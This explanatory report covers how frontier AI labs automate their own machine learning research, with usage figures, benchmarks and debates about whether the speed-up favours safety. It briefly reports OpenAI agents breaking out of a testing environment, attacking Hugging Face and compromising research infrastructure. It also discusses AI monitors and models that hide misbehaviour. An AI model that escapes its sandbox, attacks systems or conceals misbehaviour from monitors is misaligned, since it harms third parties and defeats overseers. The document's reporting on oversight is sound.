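# How frontier AI labs automate their own machine learning research, and what outside alignment groups can add

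## What machine learning research consists of and what automating it means

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data. All of today's large AI models are built with it. The companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Their researchers look for better ways to build the next model, and they now delegate part of this work to the models they already have. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies advanced AI, calls this growing delegation of research and development "AI R&D automation" in its *Technical primer* (2026).

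Most machine learning research is experimental. A researcher changes something about a model or its training, runs an experiment and measures the result. This kind of work, called ML empirics, differs from conceptual research, which people judge mainly by argument because no experiment or proof settles the matter. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, asked eight researchers how they worked for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). Their answers fitted a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. They formed hypotheses quickly and spent most of their time on implementation, though the work depended on both.

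*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, divides the same work by job. Research scientists form hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide how to allocate computing capacity. Research engineers write and debug the code, keep runs from crashing and assemble datasets. In practice the two jobs overlap a good deal.

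### One experiment in six phases

Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives a finer breakdown, sorting more than sixty tasks at a frontier lab into six categories: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It is modelled on O\*NET, the database that economists use to track automation across about 1,000 American jobs. O\*NET's closest entry to a frontier researcher lists vague tasks, such as analysing problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software, so Epoch AI's staff drew up their own list from earlier literature and brainstorming. They call it a first attempt, but OpenAI has already used it to classify the work its researchers give to AI. A small invented project illustrates the six categories.

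To train a language model, a lab feeds it text and measures how badly it predicts what comes next. That measure is a number called the loss, and lower is better. After each batch of text, the training program nudges the model's internal numbers, its parameters, in the direction that reduces the loss:

new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate sets the size of the step taken in the opposite direction. Large steps make faster progress than small ones but overshoot where small ones would settle. Researchers therefore vary the learning rate during training, following a plan called a schedule. A common schedule lowers the rate along a smooth curve from an early peak to nearly zero. Suppose a researcher suspects that holding the rate steady for most of the run and dropping it sharply in the last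 fifth would work better.

The researcher must first decide whether to pursue the idea. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this phase as deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources. The researcher can check the spare time on the computing cluster and the gains from earlier schedule changes, but such numbers aren't enough to decide whether the week would be better spent cleaning the training data. Researchers call this sort of judgement taste, and it can be partly measured. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, the field's standard tests. The systems outdid human experts in some cases, though they did not have to come up with the ideas themselves.

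The researcher next designs an experiment to test the suspicion. They will train a model of 100 million parameters on 2 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), three times under each schedule with different random starting points. If the new schedule does better, they will repeat the test with a model ten times larger and ten times as much text. The computation required is easy to estimate beforehand. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so each small run needs about 6 × 100 million × 2 billion, or 1.2 × 10¹⁸, operations, and each large run needs a hundred times as many. Making the comparison fair is harder. If the researcher tunes the new schedule carefully but leaves the old one at its default settings, the new one may do better because of the tuning rather than its shape.

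Then someone has to build it, which here means writing a few dozen lines of code. A machine can check much of this work, including whether the program runs, whether the automated tests pass, and whether the old schedule still gives the same results in the new code. This phase therefore suits an agent, an AI model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor and a computing cluster. An agent can write the code, run it, read the error message and try again within minutes. The researchers who spoke to Epoch AI in 2024 already expected engineering tasks to be easier to automate than generating ideas. But some bugs get past every test. For example, code can run without errors but begin the final drop at the wrong step, so that the experiment tests the wrong schedule.

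Under "run", Epoch AI includes watching training in progress, keeping the hardware healthy, and keeping the models that serve customers stable. Small experiments don't involve the last of these. The loss, the speed and the share of chips in use are all numbers, so an alarm can go off when one leaves its normal range. It is less clear how to respond. A sudden jump in the loss may recover within a few hundred steps or may ruin the rest of the run, and restarting from a saved copy loses the training done since that copy was saved. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring large runs as relying on rules of thumb and improvised interventions, and they found only limited data on how well AI systems help with it.

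Suppose the small runs finish with an average loss of 3.07 under the new schedule and 3.10 under the old, while runs under the same schedule differ from one another by about 0.01. Part of the analysis is arithmetic. The gap between the schedules is about three times the variation between runs, so the gain is probably real at this size. It is uncertain whether the gain will hold in a model ten times larger, since an improvement can shrink or vanish with scale. So the project goes back to "decide", and each run now costs a hundred times as much. Epoch AI split tasks of this sort more finely than other tasks because people disagree about the ones that call for taste. Its example is the choice of whether to scale up a training recipe.

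If some of the gain persists in the large runs, the researcher has to communicate it. A colleague can check every figure in the write-up against the logs, but needs more knowledge to notice a missing warning, such as that all the text was English. The result affects the next model only if the team responsible for the main training run adopts it. OpenAI describes much of AI research as work to get an improvement into one of its core models, and says that a failure at any point can hold up the whole loop. Epoch AI notes that AI systems might not need summary memos if they have other ways of passing findings to one another, so a list of what people do today may not match exactly what an automated lab would have to do.

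The project used two inputs, research labour and experiment compute. Research labour is the thinking, coding and analysis, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute is the computing capacity a lab uses to test ideas, rather than to train the final model. More of one does not fully make up for a shortage of the other. Ten agents could write the researcher code for ten schedules by the afternoon, but each promising schedule would still need its own large runs.

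If the idea works, the result is algorithmic progress, an improvement in methods that gives a better model for the same training compute or an equally good model for less. For example, the new schedule might reach the old loss with 5% less compute. If a lab finds twenty such improvements and the savings multiply, it needs only about 36% of the compute it started with (0.95 to the twentieth power).

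### From a fixed procedure to self-improvement

Such a project can be automated to different degrees. Epoch AI rates each task on its list from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large chunks under close direction, and at 4, it completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. Epoch AI's staff admit that the ratings are subjective, but rating tasks separately makes it easier to describe differences that a single figure for the whole project would hide. The schedule project, for example, might rate 4 for coding and 1 for choosing the question. Human work can also shift rather than shrink. Chan and colleagues suggest that as AI does more, people may turn to verifying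 the design and running of experiments.

A high rating does not show that AI is doing research in the full sense. A lab could write the schedule experiment as a fixed procedure: take any proposed schedule, train three small models, compare them with a well-tuned baseline, start a large run if the gain passes a threshold, and record the results in a table. An AI system could then work through hundreds of schedules overnight, but people would still have chosen the question, the comparison and the threshold.

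In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, calls this pipeline automation and distinguishes it from research automation. In pipeline automation, AI carries out procedures that people have designed, with some adaptation to context. This relies mostly on existing knowledge and needs no major new insight. Researchers have generated simple test questions for AI models this way since 2022. In research automation, AI takes over growing parts of the research process itself, including coming up with ideas. Such a system might look at the first few schedules, conclude that the whole line of work was not worth pursuing, and propose studying the data instead.

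Hobbhahn expects research automation to advance in both the length of projects and the quality of ideas. At first, AI systems manage well-scoped half-hour projects, and their novel ideas are mostly useless. Later they manage four-hour projects with hit-and-miss ideas, then projects of a day or so that nobody has scoped carefully. At the most advanced stage, they run projects for months, make almost all the decisions, and have ideas as good as a top researcher's. Research automation overlaps with the most advanced pipeline automation Hobbhahn describes, in which agents also do most of the narrow conceptual work while people steer and verify. When he wrote the post, Hobbhahn thought many safety pipelines were ready to be automated, but he was much more sceptical that AI was ready for research automation. By November 2026, AISI was reporting that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in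 some projects, while people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

All of this is partial automation. AISI uses the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) only for the full automation of a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and the research produces more capable AI, with no need for human intervention. The loop already exists under partial automation, since a better coding agent helps to build its successor even if people make every decision. Those people slow the loop down when they stop to check something, and they can also halt it. AISI observes that the greater the share of the work AI systems do, the more each generation of them shapes the next.

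A large acceleration could therefore come before recursive self-improvement (RSI) in the strict sense. In 1964, the early computer scientist I. J. Good foresaw a runaway improvement known as the "intelligence explosion". Epoch AI says that, depending on the definition, this could start well before AI research is fully automatic, because AI would already be giving researchers substantial help. Usage of the term RSI varies. OpenAI says it is making "progress toward RSI" but does not yet know how to reach "full RSI" safely.

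### What makes an improvement differential

Whether faster research is good or bad for safety depends on which research speeds up. Labs do capabilities research, which makes models more able, and alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and to check that they do. An improvement is differential if it speeds up safety work more than it speeds up capabilities work. For example, a tool would be differential if it let alignment researchers do three years' work in one year and let capabilities researchers do two years' work in the same time.

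A tool that doubled the speed of both would not, but it still would not be neutral. Chan and colleagues point out that institutions need years to understand and respond to a new technology, and that they may not get faster when research does. If all the labs' work moved twice as fast, legislators would have half as long to prepare for each new capability.

Few improvements are purely capabilities research or purely safety research. The schedule experiment looks like capabilities research, since cheaper training mostly means a stronger model for the same money. But an agent that can run it competently can also compare two versions of a monitor, a system that checks another AI model for signs of misbehaviour. Both tasks require nearly the same skills, including writing the code, running the comparison and allowing for noise. Definitions of AI R&D also differ. Toner and colleagues define it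 as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, whereas Chan and colleagues include safety and security research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log their computing work and weight it as capabilities or non-capabilities, so the boundary would have practical consequences. The proposal needs a separate supplement on where to draw it.

There is some reason to expect automation to favour capabilities over safety if nobody intervenes, because an agent can make rapid progress only on a target that somebody can measure. Capabilities research can use the loss, a number that is available within hours and nearly always better when lower. Safety research often lacks such a measure. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI systems that try to hide misbehaviour, where a falling count of bad actions could mean that the model is safer or that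 it hides them better. When the target is poor, an agent may improve the score and nothing else.

Timing can also make an improvement differential. Hobbhahn wants safety researchers to have their procedures ready before a new model arrives, so that they can immediately use each model to work on the safety of its successor. He finds monitoring promising because much of the work consists of small variations, such as changing a prompt or the mixture of training data, which need good execution more than new insight. This is empirical ML work, and an agent built for capabilities research might do it just as well.

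People disagree about how much AI has already sped up AI progress, partly because they measure different things. One measure is labour uplift, the factor by which AI multiplies the research labour done in a given time. A lab with a labour uplift of three does not progress three times as fast if a shortage of chips delays its experiments. Forecasts differ even more. At the workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or slower progress that would level off much earlier. New data may not resolve this disagreement, because the two groups start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

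People also disagree about who should automate the research. Alignment and evaluation organisations outside the frontier labs could build agents, procedures and measures for safety research, which some researchers think would help safety more than capabilities. Others reply that the labs will build the same things sooner and better for their own use, so outside work would either duplicate theirs or speed up capabilities as much as safety.

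## What AI agents now do inside the labs

OpenAI and Anthropic have started to publish figures on how much of their research they hand to AI agents. Most of these figures come from the companies' own logs, and in several cases an AI model did the grading. During 2026, agents took on much more work and succeeded more often at long tasks, while people still chose most of the research questions.

### How much OpenAI's researchers use agents

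At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of coding agents. By mid-August, according to figures OpenAI published on September 6, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of inference a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000 worth. Inference is the computation a trained model performs each time someone uses it. OpenAI valued it at the prices it charges outside customers, so its own costs may well be lower. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, so usage among those who run experiments all day could be higher.

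OpenAI also added up the time its agents spent running. Until June, they ran for fewer hours in total than the research staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour "agent-workdays" per human workday, or 24.8 hours, as eWeek calculated in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. The total includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start. A researcher who keeps four agents running for six hours uses three agent-workdays.

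Usage rose again in the autumn. In October, median usage was $2,400 per researcher per day and average runtime was 5.7 agent-workdays, according to OpenAI figures reported by The Rundown AI in *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). At the busiest point of an average day, over two thirds of the researchers had four or more agents working in parallel. The heaviest users spent as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026) in TechRadar.

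Spending quadrupled in about two months, while runtime did not quite double. Some of the gap may arise because one figure is a median and the other is an average. Prices may explain more of it, because a researcher who switches to a more expensive model spends more even if the agents do the same work.

OpenAI also surveyed 101 people about how much they valued the agents. The median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and people who have reorganized their work around a tool may fear losing it more than its contribution justifies.

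### Which tasks agents do, and how often they succeed

OpenAI sorted the tokens its agents produced into Epoch AI's six categories of research work. In January, code for research and infrastructure made up the largest share. By August, usage had grown in every category, notably in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning remained a minimal share, but token counts understate it, since an agent may write thousands of tokens of code for each sentence suggesting what to try next.

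As AI agents have provided more technical help, researchers at OpenAI have turned to their colleagues less often. Several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Posts also declined in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions.

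To measure success rates, OpenAI had an AI agent review past sessions, estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and judge whether the agent in that session had completed it. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

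In November, OpenAI reported that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October without anyone stepping in, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, so about two thirds still failed or needed help.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model for users. One likely reason is that an agent can check a training run's numbers against their normal range, whereas inference code must be both correct and fast on particular chips. A change that improves one can worsen the other.

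These differences make the overall success rate hard to interpret. Suppose researchers delegated equal numbers of training checks and inference tasks, and agents succeeded at 79% of the checks and 25% of the inference tasks. The overall rate would be 52%. If the researchers then delegated four checks for every inference task, it would rise to 68% with the same agents. OpenAI's mix of tasks did change between March and October, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement, as The Rundown AI notes. But researchers who come to trust their agents may also give them harder work, which would hide some of the models' progress.

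In interviews for the November post, OpenAI's researchers complained of "AI slop", poor work that AI systems turn out in bulk, and criticised the agents' judgement in research. Slop wastes time because someone has to read it to discover that it is useless. A wrong analysis can waste more, since a team may base its next experiments on it.

The interviewees had a more mixed view of the agents' ideas. They said people came up with the ideas they discussed for GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. One researcher had "no confidence" that their own advantage in ideas would last.

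### The automated intern and the automated researcher

In autumn 2025, OpenAI announced that it would have an "automated research intern" by September 2026, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In a post that September, OpenAI said it had reached the goal by its own measurements.

The definition covers much of the learning-rate experiment described earlier. Once a researcher has specified the two schedules and the comparison, an intern of this kind could write the code, launch the runs and tabulate the losses. The definition does not require the intern to think of the new schedule or recognise that the idea was a waste of time, and it does not include a success rate. Agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October, so they probably did not routinely finish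 multi-day tasks without help.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which it describes as a system that can work under human supervision to advance alignment and deep learning, the branch of machine learning behind today's large models. Unlike an intern, who needs someone to define the task, this system would presumably define many of its own tasks. OpenAI still expects people to supervise it, so building it would not by itself count as recursive self-improvement in the strict sense that AISI uses.

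OpenAI gives safety as one reason for building an automated AI researcher, because it could also work on alignment. It adds that this does not necessarily make rapid self-improvement desirable. The company wants the decision on whether and how to proceed to depend on keeping human control and on "informed democratic choices".

### What Anthropic has disclosed

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll, its research staff estimated that their own output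 had increased about fourfold.

Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous rate. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. That estimate does not show that Anthropic's next model arrived any sooner, because without Claude the company might have left the errors unfixed.

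Anthropic also measures how often Claude succeeds, using a separate Claude model to read each session. A session counts as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May, up from 26% six months earlier. In one such case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. A person would normally have taken two or three days.

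Anthropic's 76% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 35% for its longer tasks, because Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by how long a person would need. An engineer can settle some open-ended questions in twenty minutes, while building a tightly specified piece of infrastructure may take all day.

Claude checks code as well as writing it. An automated reviewer checks every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. When Anthropic tested the reviewer on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

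Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) covers how much of the company's research and development is done by AI, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it allocates computing capacity. Anthropic measured the first using Epoch AI's automation scale, which runs from 0 to 5. In August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. Leading corresponds to level 4 on that scale, according to the definition reported in ABC News's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026).

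To build the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 items, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned each a level of AI involvement. More than 90% of the work had reached at least the level at which AI "collaborates", but none had reached full autonomy. This account comes from *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

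The index covers much more of a researcher's job than a count of code does, and it weights tasks by the human working time they take. But Claude models made many of the judgements about Claude. The headline figure also depends on the threshold for "leads". If many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it by August. The rise from 1% to 26% therefore does not mean that Claude's contribution grew twenty-six-fold.

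Outsiders have looked more closely at Anthropic's pace of progress once, when the independent evaluator METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August 2026, according to company figures reported by IT之家. A monitoring system that checks actions before agents carry them out blocked about one in 47,000, which would be more than 20,000 in the month. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks. Only the fifty or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers.

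### AlphaEvolve and code that speeds up training

When Google DeepMind announced its AlphaEvolve agent in May 2025, it described an early case of AI improving its own training. In AlphaEvolve, Google's Gemini language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to improve a kernel involved in training Gemini. A kernel is low-level code that tells chips how to carry out a particular operation, in this case matrix multiplication. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

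A 23% increase in speed cuts the time for an operation by almost a fifth. If that saved 1% of the total training time, the operation must have taken up about a twentieth of it, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. Still, 1% of a frontier training run is worth a lot of money, and other parts of the code may offer similar savings.

Several groups have since taken up similar work. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Automating AI Research* that AI-designed kernels have gone from a curiosity to a competitive area of research. Meta has used language models to generate kernels for its own infrastructure, and other researchers have done so for Huawei's chips. Clark cautions that kernels suit AI unusually well because a machine can easily check the results. An agent can test a new kernel thousands of times to see whether it gives the same output as the old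 one and runs faster.

Anthropic gives each new model a similar exercise. The model has to speed up code that trains a small AI system as much as possible while still passing correctness tests. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026, according to Anthropic. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The small system trains on ordinary processors, as Clark points out, and its starting code clearly left plenty of room for improvement. A fifty-fold gain is unlikely on the code that trains frontier models, because engineers have already spent years tuning it.

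The leading labs differ in how openly they pursue automation. Clark calls Google DeepMind the most circumspect of the big three, although it too holds that "automation of alignment research should be done when feasible". Elon Musk has been more open about xAI, which develops the Grok models. According to ABC News, Musk said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" as the company improved Grok, though he did not quantify the change in that remark.

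### Why more activity need not mean more progress

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments in August 2026, per person who ran any, than at any time since the company began keeping track in January 2025. They also contributed code faster. OpenAI thinks agents are meaningfully speeding up its research, but it does not expect the overall pace of progress to rise as fast as these measures.

Agent runtime is perhaps the weakest guide to how useful agents are. Six hours spent retrying a failing job add as much to the total as six hours spent finding a real improvement. If a better model did the same job in one hour, recorded runtime would fall even though the agent had become more useful. Parallel work also inflates the total, because when three agents investigate the same bug, the hours of all three are counted.

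Counting lines of code has similar faults. A clumsy solution in 500 lines counts ten times as much as a neat one in 50, and someone has to maintain the extra 450. Anthropic points out that it doesn't reward staff for the amount of code they write, which removes one reason to pad the total, but an agent can still write more than the task needs.

Counting experiments comes closer to measuring research, but it doesn't measure what anyone learned from them. If agents test ten minor variations on a learning-rate schedule where a researcher would have tested only the most promising one, the count rises tenfold, but the lab may learn hardly anything more. OpenAI also had much more computing capacity in August 2026 than in early 2025, which alone would have let its staff run more experiments. The company says only that the increase is correlated with Codex adoption.

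In November OpenAI divided its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include agent usage, and the outputs include lines of code, experiments and a score on ECI, Epoch AI's index of model capability. But for someone who wants to know how fast AI is improving, code and experiments are still inputs, because a lab uses them to make a better model. Of these three outputs, only the ECI score measures the model itself.

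Capability scores also have drawbacks, as METR (2026) explained in a July note. They lag behind the research, because nobody can measure an ability until a model has it. Improvements in the scores also come from human work and more training compute as well as from the work of AI systems, so an analyst has to estimate the effects of people and compute before crediting AI. METR adds that reports of AI's contributions to research are biased towards successes.

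Agents can also produce results faster than people can check them. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised fourteen others. The Rundown AI suggests that a surge of AI-generated research could put a similar burden on the labs. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. Compute may also become a bottleneck.

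### Where the compute went when OpenAI restricted Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). On July 20, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service that its training depended on, then restored it with tighter restrictions. For two weeks it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. Some work on Astra continued, but until August 6 most of the compute for it went to runs that tested the new safety and security measures.

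On August 7, preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have cyberattack abilities that OpenAI classes as critical. In response, the company confined the model to research environments with higher security. OpenAI then compared its allocation of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation, before and after the change. In the following week, the allocation to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decline.

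These percentages imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the GPUs in the workloads that OpenAI analysed, or 100 for every 293 or so on other models. After the restriction, Astra lost 59 of those 100 and the other models gained 50, so the total fell from 393 to 384, or by about 2%.

Researchers similarly reported finding other uses for compute that the new rules kept them from spending on Astra. OpenAI concludes that compute stays valuable when a lab introduces new controls and will naturally shift to other research. A rule that covers only the strongest model may therefore slow work on that model much more than it slows the lab as a whole.

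The GPUs may have done less valuable work after the move, since researchers had presumably put them on Astra for a reason. OpenAI's comparison also covers only one week of reinforcement learning. It groups the work by model, so it doesn't show whether the freed GPUs went to safety experiments, to making smaller models more capable, or to both. Telling these apart would require a log of each job's purpose, such as the one Dean and Larsen propose.

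## Which abilities are trained for this purpose, and how

Frontier labs publish little about how they train models to do research. Academic groups and smaller companies publish much more, including full recipes for turning an ordinary language model into a research agent. Public benchmarks show how well the frontier labs' models do similar work.

### Why labs put AI research first

AI researcher Daniel Paleka argues in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) that every company serious about winning the AI race is trying to automate AI research before other jobs. Training a model to do accountancy makes money, but training it to do AI research also helps the lab build its next model, which may be better at accountancy too. On this view, a lab has little reason to automate other jobs yet, except to earn revenue or attract investors and staff. Paleka therefore expects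 AI research to be automated fairly steadily, and most other work to be automated later and more abruptly.

The argument depends on labs being able to choose which abilities improve. According to Paleka, labs mostly trained on more and more internet text from about 2019 to 2023, and models got better at nearly everything. Since then, labs have relied more on selected data and on practice environments for reinforcement learning, so someone has to decide what the models practise.

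Paleka lists work that would make good training tasks for a model, such as turning instructions into code, working out what a researcher meant, launching experiments, fixing small failures and spotting anomalies in data. These tasks take up much of a researcher's day, and a lab can produce many examples with clear right answers. Researchers also do them at a keyboard, so a lab could record its staff and train a model to imitate them.

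The labs' goals and some of their test results and usage figures are public. Clark notes that a startup called Recursive Superintelligence raised $500 million from investors to automate AI research. But Paleka inferred the training methods, including the recording of staff, from what would be useful to a lab. A company that cared only about revenue might also concentrate on coding, because other businesses pay for coding agents.

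### What the benchmarks ask of an agent

Most research tasks require an agent to write code for hours without losing track. METR measures this ability by time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Clark puts the horizon at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Some of the tasks used for such estimates come from RE-Bench, which compares agents' results with people's on open-ended machine learning research problems.

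MLE-bench, made by OpenAI, tests whether an agent can run experiments and learn from them. It uses 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The agent receives the data and a task description, trains a model and submits predictions, which a program scores against hidden answers. The agent wins a medal if its score passes that competition's threshold. The best system won medals in 16.9% of the competitions in October 2024 and 64.4% in February 2026, according to Clark.

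Many later results cover only MLE-Bench Lite, a subset of 22 competitions. *MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol won medals in 77.3% of them. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.8% for AiScientist, a team of agents that share notes and code through files. The two groups used different chips and time limits, and a single medal changes a score by 4.5 points, so these results don't reliably show which system is better. In a competition to detect insulting comments, AiScientist ran 74 rounds of experiments in 23 hours without help. Its score on its own test data rose from 0.903 to 0.982, where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect system gets 1.

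Reproducing a paper is much easier with the original code. In CORE-Bench, the agent is given the code and must install its dependencies, run it and answer questions about the output. The best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. In PaperBench, the agent must rebuild a paper's experiments from scratch, although papers often leave out details that affect the result. In 2025 the best agent met 21% of the grading criteria, while top machine learning PhDs met 41% in 48 hours. Chen and colleagues have since reported 33.7% for AiScientist and 29.5% for GPT-5.5 in Codex, but they used a newer AI model as the grader, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the 2025 figures.

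Agents have improved fastest at making training code run faster. In Anthropic's speed-up exercise, described earlier, the average gain rose from 16.5-fold in November 2025 to 30-fold in February 2026 and 52-fold in April. Agents did worse on other tests from 2025. In one, which was based on speeding up the training of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the best agents recovered only 46% of the gains that people had made, even with hints.

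That figure comes from *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for post-training, the work of turning a pretrained model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small pretrained model, one test to improve it on, internet access and ten hours on a single high-end chip, but no starter code or training data. It may not train on the test questions or substitute a different model.

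One log shows how an agent repaired a failed experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 was training a model to write short Python functions and began with about 203,000 examples. The run hit a time limit after nearly six hours, when it was only 38% complete. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a shorter run, replaced a missing file that had stopped the model from loading, and trained the model again. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and fees for the agent came to $4.62. The repairs were competent, but a short trial could have revealed that the first run would take about 15 hours, before the agent lost more than half its time.

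In March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2% across all the models and tests, while the developers' official post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The untrained models scored 7.5%, or 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the agents' gain may therefore have come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. AnotherWrapper's *Posttrain Bench* (2026), a leaderboard page, listed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 36.6% in August. If the conditions were the same, Kimi K3 achieved about two thirds of the official versions' gain over the untrained models.

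Agents sometimes beat the official versions on a single test. One agent trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own release scored 67%. But Google trained its release for many uses, not just the one the agent focused on. All the agents relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, a familiar method in which a model imitates example answers, and only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning.

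### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released *autoresearch*, a small program that lets an agent run machine learning experiments overnight. It has three main files. The first prepares the data and measures the results, and the agent may not change it. The second is the training script, which the agent may change in any way. The third contains instructions in plain English, which a person writes and revises.

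The agent edits the training script, runs it for exactly five minutes and reads the score. It keeps the edit if the score improved, otherwise restores the old script, and then starts again. This gives about 12 experiments an hour. The score is the number of bits the trained model would need to encode each byte of unseen text, so a lower number means better predictions. Counting per byte keeps the comparison fair even if the agent changes how the model splits text into tokens.

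Suppose the current script scores 0.990. The agent tries the late drop in learning rate from the earlier example, gets 0.985 and keeps the change. It then doubles the size of the model and gets 0.997, because the larger model trains on less text in five minutes. The loop discards this second change, even though the larger model might have scored better after a day of training. Karpathy acknowledges that the loop finds the best model for a particular chip and time budget.

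Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that Karpathy's agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Applied together to a larger model, they cut training time by 11%. Testing them on a larger model was an important check, because when an agent tries hundreds of changes, some will score better by luck. The result doesn't show that all 20 helped, and the larger model was still small. Karpathy predicted that all frontier labs would do the same with many agents at once, testing ideas on small models and then trying the best ones on larger models. But his training script and model had only 630 lines of code, far fewer than a frontier lab's training code.

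Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, a set of older methods that search automatically for good model designs and settings. Karpathy answered that the older methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up online.

Later tests partly support both sides. *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) describes a comparison in which researchers fixed the compute and varied only the method for choosing the next trial. When the methods could choose only from a fixed set of settings, classical search consistently beat language models. The gap narrowed substantially when the language model could edit the code. Avoiding out-of-memory crashes mattered more than trying a wide variety of ideas.

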